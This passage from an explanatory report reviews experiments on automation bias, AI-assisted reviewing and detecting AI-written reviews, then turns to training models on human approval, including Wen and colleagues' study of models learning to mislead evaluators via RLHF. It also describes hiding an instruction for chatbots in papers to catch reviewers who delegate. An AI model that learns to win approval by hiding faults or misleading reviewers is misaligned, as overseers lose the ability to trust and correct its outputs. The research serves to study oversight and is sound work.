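| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Rare errors can't explain this result, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The results show that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but not how often it misleads them in a clinic, because the suggestions were invented and no patient depended on the ratings.

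A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, but a model-written reply that leaves out an urgent warning might have a similar effect, because the reviewer may infer from the omission that the case is routine.

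In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of faulty advice from a language model. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

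Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The faulty set also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. Only three of the six cases in the faulty set had planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, the errors lowered reasoning scores in them by about 28 points.

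### When evidence of the error is available

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers stop trusting a system once they have seen it fail. The first experiment had 105 physicians and the second had 118. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

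The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label, so the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero. At the end, the physicians gave these average ratings:

| True effectiveness | Rating for patients labelled highly sensitive | Rating for patients labelled less sensitive |
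|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Following the labels also kept the physicians from collecting evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so each physician had only about three untreated patients in that group for comparison. People who review model outputs usually have even less evidence, because they may never learn what happened after they approved a draft.

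The experiments were artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or well tested. All the labels came from an AI, so the results don't show that the physicians would have been more sceptical of a colleague.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a good system gets worse. They had 48 people (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students) classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the image on the screen didn't match the sound.

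Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. They rejected some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have given them a score of zero at the end. But from the second set of recordings onward, they did worse with the AI than people did without it. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

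Half the participants had also classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. These first answers didn't become significantly less accurate, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline, but the participants did become less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants began to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI. An organisation therefore can't rely on its reviewers to report that a model has deteriorated. It needs to track the model's error rate separately, for example by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of outputs every week.

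### Is the machine to blame?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The evidence mostly supports them. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment also left much of the error in a wrong grade uncorrected when they thought a colleague had proposed it.

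If they are right, organisations should pay less attention to labels and more to when a reviewer sees somebody else's answer. Advice from a model is still riskier than advice from a colleague because it comes with every item rather than now and then. A single model can also give every reviewer the same wrong advice, leading them to make the same mistake.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An obvious way to keep reviewers independent is to have them commit to a verdict before they see the model's. Two experiments from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this works. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. For each scenario, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer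 counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. The table compares Yan's results with those from the last ten heart sounds in the other experiment.

| | Correct after judging first | Correct after seeing the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Trainee teachers, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Heart sounds, AI always wrong | 52.1% | 64.6% |

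Judging first protected the trainee teachers from bad advice and did little or no harm when the advice was good. Those who judged first copied the misleading recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the recommendation first. With the heart sounds, judging first seemed to make things worse, but with only 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Yan's experiment was larger, with 148 people in this comparison, but they all came from one university and Yan had not registered the analysis in advance.

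The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Yan's participants had to choose a reason, and the evidence for it was in the text in front of them, so they could check the recommendation against it. Someone who thinks they heard a faint murmur has no comparable evidence to check when a supposedly 96% accurate system disagrees. Reviewing a reply to a patient is more like Yan's task if the reviewer writes down a reason as well as a verdict.

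This remedy is harder to apply to a final check because the reviewer is judging the model's answer itself. The reviewer can still read the patient's message and record before reading the draft, and note what the reply has to contain, such as the correct dose or advice to seek urgent care. The physicians who missed two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies all worked from a draft. Making notes first takes time, so it makes most sense for messages where a mistake could do serious harm.

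When the AI was unreliable, revising made the heart-sound participants' answers worse. An organisation could record each reviewer's first verdict and, if it conflicts with the model's, send both answers to a colleague without saying which came from the model. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it would preserve the independent judgement that people otherwise tend to give up.

### Warnings, explanations and training

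In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging which colour of cell was more common. An AI gave the wrong answer for one type of image, which made up ten of the first 60. Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those images. Students who had read that it was 80% correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read that it was 20% wrong misclassified 13%.

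The only statistically significant difference was between the last group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the 60 images. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also helped. But in a third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

The uninformed students later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other groups' estimates were. They had noticed that it made mistakes and still followed it. A reviewer can know how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

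Other research is less encouraging about warnings. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even though they knew that the system was unreliable. The difficulty of the task could explain this. A reminder to look carefully is useful for judging which of two colours is more common, because anyone who looks carefully can see the answer, but it does little for a clinician who can't tell what a shadow on an X-ray means. Warnings should therefore work best on errors that the reviewer can check, such as a wrong dose that can be compared with the patient's record.

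Having the model explain its answer doesn't reliably protect people from its errors either, since it can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which a biased AI lowered 457 clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy.

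The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the faulty recommendations still misled them. The course was not enough, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because there were no untrained physicians for comparison. As with the *BMJ*'s training for peer reviewers, an organisation should test whether training raises the catch rate and whether the gain lasts.

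### Slower reading, breaks and planted errors

Forcing people to slow down has a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to stop people from missing rare targets more often than common ones. These include delaying people's responses, showing each image in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not yet looked at. Filming the participants improved their searches overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. A minimum reading time for each draft would stop instant approvals, but the reviewer could spend that time looking at the wrong sentence.

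Regular breaks and rotation are common advice for monotonous work. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) is the largest relevant test. Two people read each mammogram in England's breast-screening programme. For half the batches, the researchers reversed the order for the second reader, who therefore started with the cases the first reader read last. Across nearly 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with reversed order and 0.87% with the usual order. Tiredness within a batch therefore seems to have caused few missed cancers. The trial provides little evidence about long shifts, and it didn't test whether moving people to another task makes them less inclined to trust a particular system.

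Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their catch rate. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, where only 10% of the displays contained a T. In one part of the experiment they added 50 displays with feedback, and the students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

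Further experiments by Becker and colleagues showed that planting targets worked more by making targets seem common than by providing feedback. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit was greatest for the kind that the planted ones resembled. Planting wrong doses may therefore not help reviewers catch missing warnings, so an organisation should plant each kind of error that it most wants to catch.

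Chen and Howe were more pessimistic because they tested planted targets against a stronger alternative, a second reader. They assigned each image one first reader instead of two and used the time saved for planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, the readers caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they distinguished targets from non-targets about as well as with double reading. With only 14 first readers, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Together, the two studies suggest that planted errors can help a lone reviewer, but that an organisation with the budget for a second reviewer may do as well by hiring one.

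The number of planted errors also matters. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, raising the share from 1% to 10% takes 100 extra drafts with planted errors, which add an hour of reading at 36 seconds a draft. If the catch rate then rose from 70% to 84%, as it did in the search for rare luggage items, the reviewer would catch one or two more real faults. That is worth the extra hour if the fault is a dangerous dose, but not if it is a clumsy sentence.

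### Workload

None of these remedies works if reviewers have too much to read, and language models make it easy to produce more. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions at its two previous editions. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the STOC programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

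The committee now limits each author to five submissions and publishes them with the authors' names. It also requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The limit affects only the most prolific authors, and submissions roughly doubled despite it. The video may help reviewers more, because someone who doesn't understand a proof will find it hard to explain.

Before setting a target for its reviewers, an organisation can calculate how much they could read in the time allowed. People read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so 36 seconds is enough for about 145 words, with no time left to open the patient's record. If the number of drafts doubles and the staff stays the same, each draft gets 18 seconds, enough for about 70 words. A reviewer who approves a draft in less time than it takes to read can't have read all of it, though a longer time doesn't prove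 that the reviewer did.

### Reviews that reviewers didn't write

Overloaded reviewers can also hand the work to a chatbot. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. These two figures can't be compared to find a trend, because one is a share of text and the other a share of whole reviews. They are broadly in line with the 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers who admitted using a language model despite a ban.

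Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of crowd workers asked to summarise texts had used a language model to do it. In a follow-up experiment, asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share from about 30% to about 15%. Summarising is especially tempting to delegate, so the rate may be lower when workers only choose between two answers. It may also have risen since 2023.

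Delegating to the same chatbot weakens a panel even if the chatbot is as good as the reviewers it replaces. If any one of three independent reviewers can stop a draft and each catches a third of faults, together they catch 70%. If two of them paste the draft into the same chatbot, which also catches a third and gives both the same verdict, the panel has two independent opinions and catches 56%. If all three do it, the panel catches 33%, the same as one reviewer. When annotators delegate, developers who believe they are training a model on human preferences may be training it on another model's.

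### What detectors can establish

A detector is more useful for estimating how common AI-written reviews are than for accusing a particular reviewer. Suppose AI wrote 20% of a conference's 76,000 reviews, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. About 96% of its flags will be correct, but it will also flag about 600 reviews that people wrote themselves. If AI wrote only 1% of the reviews, more than half the flags will be wrong.

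Detectors' error rates may also differ between groups of people. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors may do much better, but anyone who plans to penalise reviewers should first test the detector on reviews that people from each group are known to have written themselves.

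People who act on a detector's score are also susceptible to automation bias. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* warns that a score such as 87% can seem precise and authoritative even to teachers who know that detectors make mistakes.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only whether a person or a chatbot wrote the review. It would flag a reviewer who studied the paper for days and then had a chatbot tidy up the notes, but clear one who never opened the paper and rewrote a chatbot's verdict by hand.

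Conference organisers can get stronger evidence by hiding an instruction for chatbots in the paper, such as one to include an unusual phrase in the review. If the phrase appears, the reviewer almost certainly gave the paper to a chatbot. Reviewers who use chatbots can still go undetected, because the chatbot may ignore the instruction or the reviewer may delete the phrase.

In a final check, a reviewer's judgement matters more than their wording. An organisation can plant errors in its drafts, have both its reviewers and popular chatbots check them, and compare which errors each misses. If a reviewer's catches and misses consistently match one chatbot's, even among errors that colleagues find equally easy, the reviewer is probably passing on that chatbot's verdicts.

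## Deciding whether to give reviewers AI assistance

A language model can help a reviewer by suggesting a verdict, looking up evidence or listing possible faults for the reviewer to confirm. This should work well if people and models make different mistakes, because each could then catch what the other misses. Researchers call this *complementarity*.

People and models notice different things. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models' reviews of 300 ICLR papers with those by the conference's referees. The models more often criticized missing comparisons with rival methods, while the referees more often criticized computing costs. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some were impressed that the AI had opened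 a paper's code and found mistakes in it, which one of them thought a human referee would not have done.

Reviewers who see the model's assessment may stop noticing problems the model misses. If that happens, combining human and AI review loses its intended advantage.

### A test with 416 people

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online and paid $15 for about an hour's work. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets related to AI safety. In one, people judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, and in another, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Others covered facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning puzzles and users' preferences between two replies.

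Three people answered each item without help, three with one kind of AI assistance, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that panel's verdict.

In *Top-N assistance*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks its three most likely answers and writes a short reason for each. The rater sees them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, and then gives a final answer. Seeing alternatives is meant to help raters recognise when the model's top answer is wrong.

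*Iterative subtask delegation* tries to save people's effort for the parts of a task that the model is unsure about. It used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which works through these steps:

1. It states the overall aim and splits the task into smaller questions.
2. It answers each question several times and takes the share of matching answers as its confidence.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which the rater can change, and leaves the others for the rater.
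4. It either splits unresolved questions further or combines the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

Without help, the panels were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who picked the right source whenever either was right would score 78.0%. On the held-out items, this ceiling was higher for people paired with either model (78–79%) than for the two models paired with each other (75%). People were slightly less accurate than either model on those items, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes than the two models' mistakes did with each other.

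Reaching that ceiling requires knowing whether to trust the person or the model on each item. Shi and colleagues tried to predict this from signals such as the person's and the model's confidence, testing 260 combinations of datasets, signals and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

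### How a steady average hides the loss

Assistance hardly changed the panels' overall accuracy, which was 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtasks. An organisation that tracked only this figure would conclude that the help made little difference. Shi and colleagues instead tracked two other quantities:

- *Opportunity* is the share of items that the panel gets right and the model gets wrong.
- *Risk* is the share that the panel gets wrong and the model gets right.

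The ceiling for the combination is then

$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \text{model's accuracy} + \text{opportunity}$$

Choosing perfectly between two sources can improve on the better one by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk. If either is zero, one source is right whenever the other is, and combining them gains nothing. For unassisted panels and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so the largest possible gain was 12.7 percentage points.

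The following table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 items, so the counts are rounded.

| | Panel right where the model was right | Panel right where the model was wrong | Panel right in total | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 | 780 |
| Top-N, compared with Sonnet | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 | 724 |
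| No help, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 | 766 |
| Subtasks, compared with Gemini | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 | 714 |

With Top-N, the panel gained 48 correct verdicts where Sonnet was already right and lost 56 where Sonnet was wrong. Its accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Subtasks raised the panel's overall accuracy by two points, but its accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that already has the model's answer needs reviewers mainly to catch the model's errors, and both kinds of assistance made the panel worse at that.

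In the household robot tasks, unassisted panels correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for panels with Top-N assistance and 84.9% for panels with subtask assistance. Assisted panels also approved more of the safe plans, so assistance lowered both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate.

### Why the corrections disappeared

With Top-N, raters often saw the right answer and still chose a wrong one. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked suggestion was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. Among raters who picked one of the suggestions, only 11% chose the right one in the deception dataset and 16% in the dataset of users' preferences. The ranking was hidden, so the raters can't have deferred to it. The written reasons may have swayed them, or they too may have found the wrong answer more plausible.

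In one conversation, an assistant told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumed that the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information. All three unassisted raters called that reply deceptive. Three other raters saw suggestions for both verdicts, and two of them accepted Sonnet's preferred verdict, that the reply was truthful.

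Splitting questions into subtasks was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions the model filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so the raters were mostly reviewing finished answers. The splitting also caused errors. For a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its answers to the subtasks. Each rater started from a different one of these answers, and they named three different directors, all wrong.

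Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate online study and can't show that participants were randomly assigned, so some of the differences in results may come from differences between the participants. The groups also varied in size, with 11 people working without help on the robot tasks, 21 with Top-N and 43 with subtasks. The researchers used only one model for each method, so they can't separate the method's effect from the model's. Paid online raters may follow suggestions more readily than specialists do, although the radiologists and physicians in earlier experiments also followed many wrong suggestions.

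The measure is also imperfect. "Where the model was wrong" refers to the model's answer when it worked alone, which could differ from what it suggested to raters. On two datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted. That may help explain why Top-N cut the panels' accuracy by 26.3 points on one of them, a set of factual questions. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so in most everyday uses models would make fewer errors for people to correct.

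An earlier study that inspired both methods, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People got few of these questions right without help, so they had less accuracy to lose. But this study doesn't show that assistance helps people correct a model either, since most of the gain came from people adopting its correct answers.

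### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a form of help that avoided the loss. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They trained an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

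The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Confidence worked better as a guide here than in the study by Shi and colleagues, perhaps because there was only one kind of task and the fact-checker's confidence closely tracked its accuracy.

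Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
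| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing raters search results and quotations from the AI fact-checker helped when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. A rater who sees only a quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence, so the model's faulty reasoning is less likely to mislead them.

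Other ways to prevent the harm worked less well. A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither misled nor helped them. The arguments were long, and the raters may have ignored them.

When panels of raters who were given evidence judged the uncertain sentences, the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. This probably overstates the benefit of the evidence, because Jain and colleagues reopened the experiment to people who had practised the task in earlier rounds. They also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

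With practice, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% accuracy on all the sentences in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, showing raters evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than raters who had no help. Assistance that helps new reviewers can therefore stop helping them, or make them less accurate, once they have experience.

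The task suited this approach because reviewers can often check a sentence's accuracy against a web page. They can check the doses and dates in a reply to a patient in a similar way if the software displays the relevant line of the patient's record beside each one, but the record has no line that would let them check the reply's tone.

### Models that look for errors

AI assistance for reviewing a program or a scientific paper is usually a list of suspected errors. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to criticise code. According to Shi and colleagues, people performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone. Jain and colleagues say its developers described a trade-off between covering more problems and inventing fewer.

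In more recent tests with code, reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs in a small set of functions on every run. Detection was less consistent for bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the convention and the model. For example, aircraft maintenance may be due after a certain number of flying hours or a certain number of flights, whichever comes first, but the faulty code waited for both. An AI critic needs these conventions in writing, or a reviewer who knows them.

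AI critics also create work, because someone has to consider their suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers' suggestions, though some of the rejected suggestions may have been sound.

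*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) also used planted errors, testing AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 of them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, while running the same model again found nothing new. The best system caught more than twice the share of errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, but the errors were different and Litvak's test included no human reviewers.

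All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and data exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies also did poorly on omissions, so people and models may both tend to miss them.

Different models can catch some of the errors that the other misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model caught 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by a strong model from another company caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may simply have been the better reviewer.

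Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves the cited papers to check citations. These are the shares that four of the systems caught in astrophysics, all with detailed instructions:

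| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Running code helped Claude find wrong numbers, and retrieving the cited papers helped Skepthical find false citations. Skepthical's advantage on citations disappeared in machine learning, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seemed better. GPT-5.5 had the highest total in that field, at 81%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies.

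The choice of model and instructions mattered even more than the tools. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3%. Two small models trained to review papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field.

Other tests have given much lower figures. The best reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of the errors in 115 papers with one error each, and some of the errors it missed appeared in its working log but not in its final review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models on 145 errors in papers submitted to ICLR. They caught 12.1%, or 22.2% when instructed to check the paper's claims against its tables and figures. Half of their reviews of text-only copies described figures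 they had never received. Newer models would probably do better, but results vary so much that an organisation can infer almost nothing from "reviewed by AI" until it has tested the particular system on the kinds of errors found in its own work.

### What to show, when to show it and what to track

If an AI checker catches many more faults than the reviewers do, using it is worthwhile even if it makes them less careful. Suppose a checker catches 70 of 100 faulty drafts, and a reviewer who hasn't seen its results catches a third of the other 30. Together they catch 80. If reviewers see the checker's results first, and their catch rate on those 30 drafts falls as steeply as accuracy fell with Top-N, they catch about 6 instead of 10. The total is then 76, still far more than the 33 a reviewer would catch alone.

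This assumes that someone confirms every fault the checker finds. It also assumes that the faults it misses are no harder than average for people to find, which is unlikely for omissions. The benefit is smaller if the checker is only about as good as the reviewers, as Sonnet and Gemini were in the study by Shi and colleagues. Reviewers who copy such a checker add little.

The evidence favours showing reviewers sources without a verdict. A list of suspected errors is harder to present neutrally, because it implies that everything not on it is fine. Each entry should point to a specific sentence and to the source that seems to contradict it, so that the reviewer can check it quickly. The list should also be short. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, and at one minute per comment, a reviewer would need most of an hour for each paper.

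It is probably safest to show reviewers the AI's list of objections after they have read the draft and recorded a verdict. Experiments on judging first have given conflicting results, but this order adds little work because reviewers have to read the draft anyway. They could then add objections freely but would have to give a reason for withdrawing one, so that a fault only they noticed isn't dropped just because the AI didn't mention it. Sources should be available from the start because reviewers need them while they read.

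To find out whether AI assistance does harm, an organisation has to measure reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The organisation can run the AI checker on drafts with planted errors, sort the errors into those the checker catches and those it misses, and then randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the checker. The most important figure is the reviewers' catch rate on the errors that the checker misses. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 37% to 21%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 120 verdicts on such errors in each group. The test should also include sound drafts and errors that the checker catches, because reviewers who only saw the checker fail would soon stop trusting it.

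The two groups' results must also be processed the same way. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because people had typed their answers in the wrong format, but discarded almost none of the ratings made with subtasks. That difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

An organisation should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the checker, and again after reviewers have had a few months of practice. If the checker's help no longer raises reviewers' catch rate on any kind of error, they can work without it. The checker can then run separately, and a colleague can look into any fault that only the checker reports.

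## Allowing for models trained on human approval

The remedies so far are meant to improve how people check a model's drafts, and they treat those drafts as fixed. But when developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, the drafts change too. The comparison with peer review is weakest here, because a developer can adjust a model over many thousands of verdicts until it produces what reviewers approve, whether or not the output is correct.

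### Quality, bias and noise

Suppose that a rating is the sum of three parts:

$$R = Q + B + N$$

Here $Q$ is the output's true quality, $B$ is the bias that all the reviewers share, such as a liking for long or confident answers, and $N$ is one reviewer's individual noise. All three are measured from their averages. If they are independent and follow bell curves, the quality to expect from an output with rating $R$ is

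$$\text{expected quality} = R \times \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{\sigma^2_Q + \sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_N}$$

If quality, shared bias and luck have equal variances, the fraction is one third, so an output rated three points above average is only one point better in quality, on average. Shared bias adds another point, and luck adds the third.

Averaging several reviewers' ratings shrinks the noise but leaves the shared bias. For an average rating of three points above the norm, the parts are:

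| Reviewers | Quality | Shared bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

In this example, training on approval improves the outputs, but half of the apparent improvement is bias, however many reviewers take part. The share of bias is larger when a model's answers are already about as accurate as it can make them but still vary a great deal in how persuasive they are. With a variance of 0.25 for quality and 1 for bias, a three-point gain from an unlimited panel contains 0.6 points of quality and 2.4 of bias.

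The same process can make a final check less effective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 33 of them. If training removes only the kinds of fault that reviewers notice, the new model produces 67 faulty drafts per 1,000 and reviewers catch none. Patients still receive 67 faulty replies, so the training has done no harm, but the catch rate has fallen from 33% to zero. An organisation that looked only at approvals would think the model had stopped making errors. If training instead hides some of the faults that reviewers used to catch, for example by making the model state a wrong dose more confidently, patients receive more faulty replies than before.

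### A direct test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real reviewers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two small models further to earn approval, and had people judge 250 outputs from before that training and 250 from after.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes, with the passage available, to decide whether the model was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so an ordinary reader could read about a fifth of one in that time. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own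 test cases.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of passage. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they approximated human judgment by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

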